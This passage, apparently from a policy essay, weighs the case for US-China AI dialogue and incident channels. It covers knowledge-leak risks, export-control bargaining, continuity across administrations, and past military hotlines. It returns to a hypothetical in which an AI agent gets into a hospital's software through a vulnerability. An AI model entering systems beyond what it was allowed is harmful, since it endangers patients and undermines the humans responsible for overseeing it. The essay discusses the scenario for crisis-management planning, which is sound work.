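Opponents of more dialogue worry that American experts could give away sensitive knowledge. IAPS distinguishes two risks. Participants might help a rival build more powerful AI, or they might reveal how powerful their own country's AI is. Sharing some safety techniques carries the first risk because they also make models more useful. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it easier to control but also more helpful to an army.

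Choosing subjects carefully can prevent most leaks of sensitive information in ordinary talks, but an emergency is harder. China would need to know how the agent got into the hospital's software to fix the vulnerability, but that knowledge could also be used in an attack. The company could report the vulnerability to the software's maker, as security researchers often do, and send Beijing only what the hospital needed to block the agent. This would still reveal some sensitive information, and the governments would have to weigh that against the risk that Beijing treats the accident as an attack.

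A second worry is that Beijing will use the talks to seek relief from export controls, as it did in Geneva, according to China-US Focus. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude the subject from the talks. CNAS (2024) thought it impossible to avoid entirely and advised moving on quickly to shared interests.

Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can demand concessions in return for a channel that both believe they need. Events in November offer some support, since the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI despite the new chip restrictions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The reply is less convincing for exchanges on testing, because Chinese researchers can argue that they need access to American models to test properly. An incident channel requires no such access, so it is easier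 to protect from bargaining.

Chinese officials have their own reason for caution, since Washington may abandon the talks after the next election. The Geneva channel lapsed when Biden left office. If Asia Society's scheme takes two years, it might be ready only months before the November 2028 presidential election, and the next administration could drop it before it proves useful.

The MMCA's history suggests a partial way to keep an AI channel going when presidents change. Because the two defense ministries signed a text and officers meet on a regular schedule, the arrangement continues unless a new president decides to end it. Career staff could give an AI channel similar protection, and Congress could give CAISI a lasting role in law. These steps would not stop Beijing from suspending the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed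 to view the earlier AI talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, somewhat like past climate talks. If so, Beijing may suspend new talks to protest something unrelated.

The most serious objection is that new offices achieve little without political will. China had telephone lines to Washington in 1999, 2001 and 2023 but did not answer them, and its leaders might ignore a sixth or seventh channel too. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected the more ambitious idea of using arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require.

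The strongest reply is that leaders sometimes want to talk. In 2020, American officials learned that the PLA feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Ruhl cites the call as evidence that such lines can help, but concedes that China has often ignored them. The link was useful because Milley wanted to talk and someone in Beijing was willing to listen. In the hospital case, officials in both capitals might be just as willing, but at hour 36 the Americans would still have to work out whom to call.
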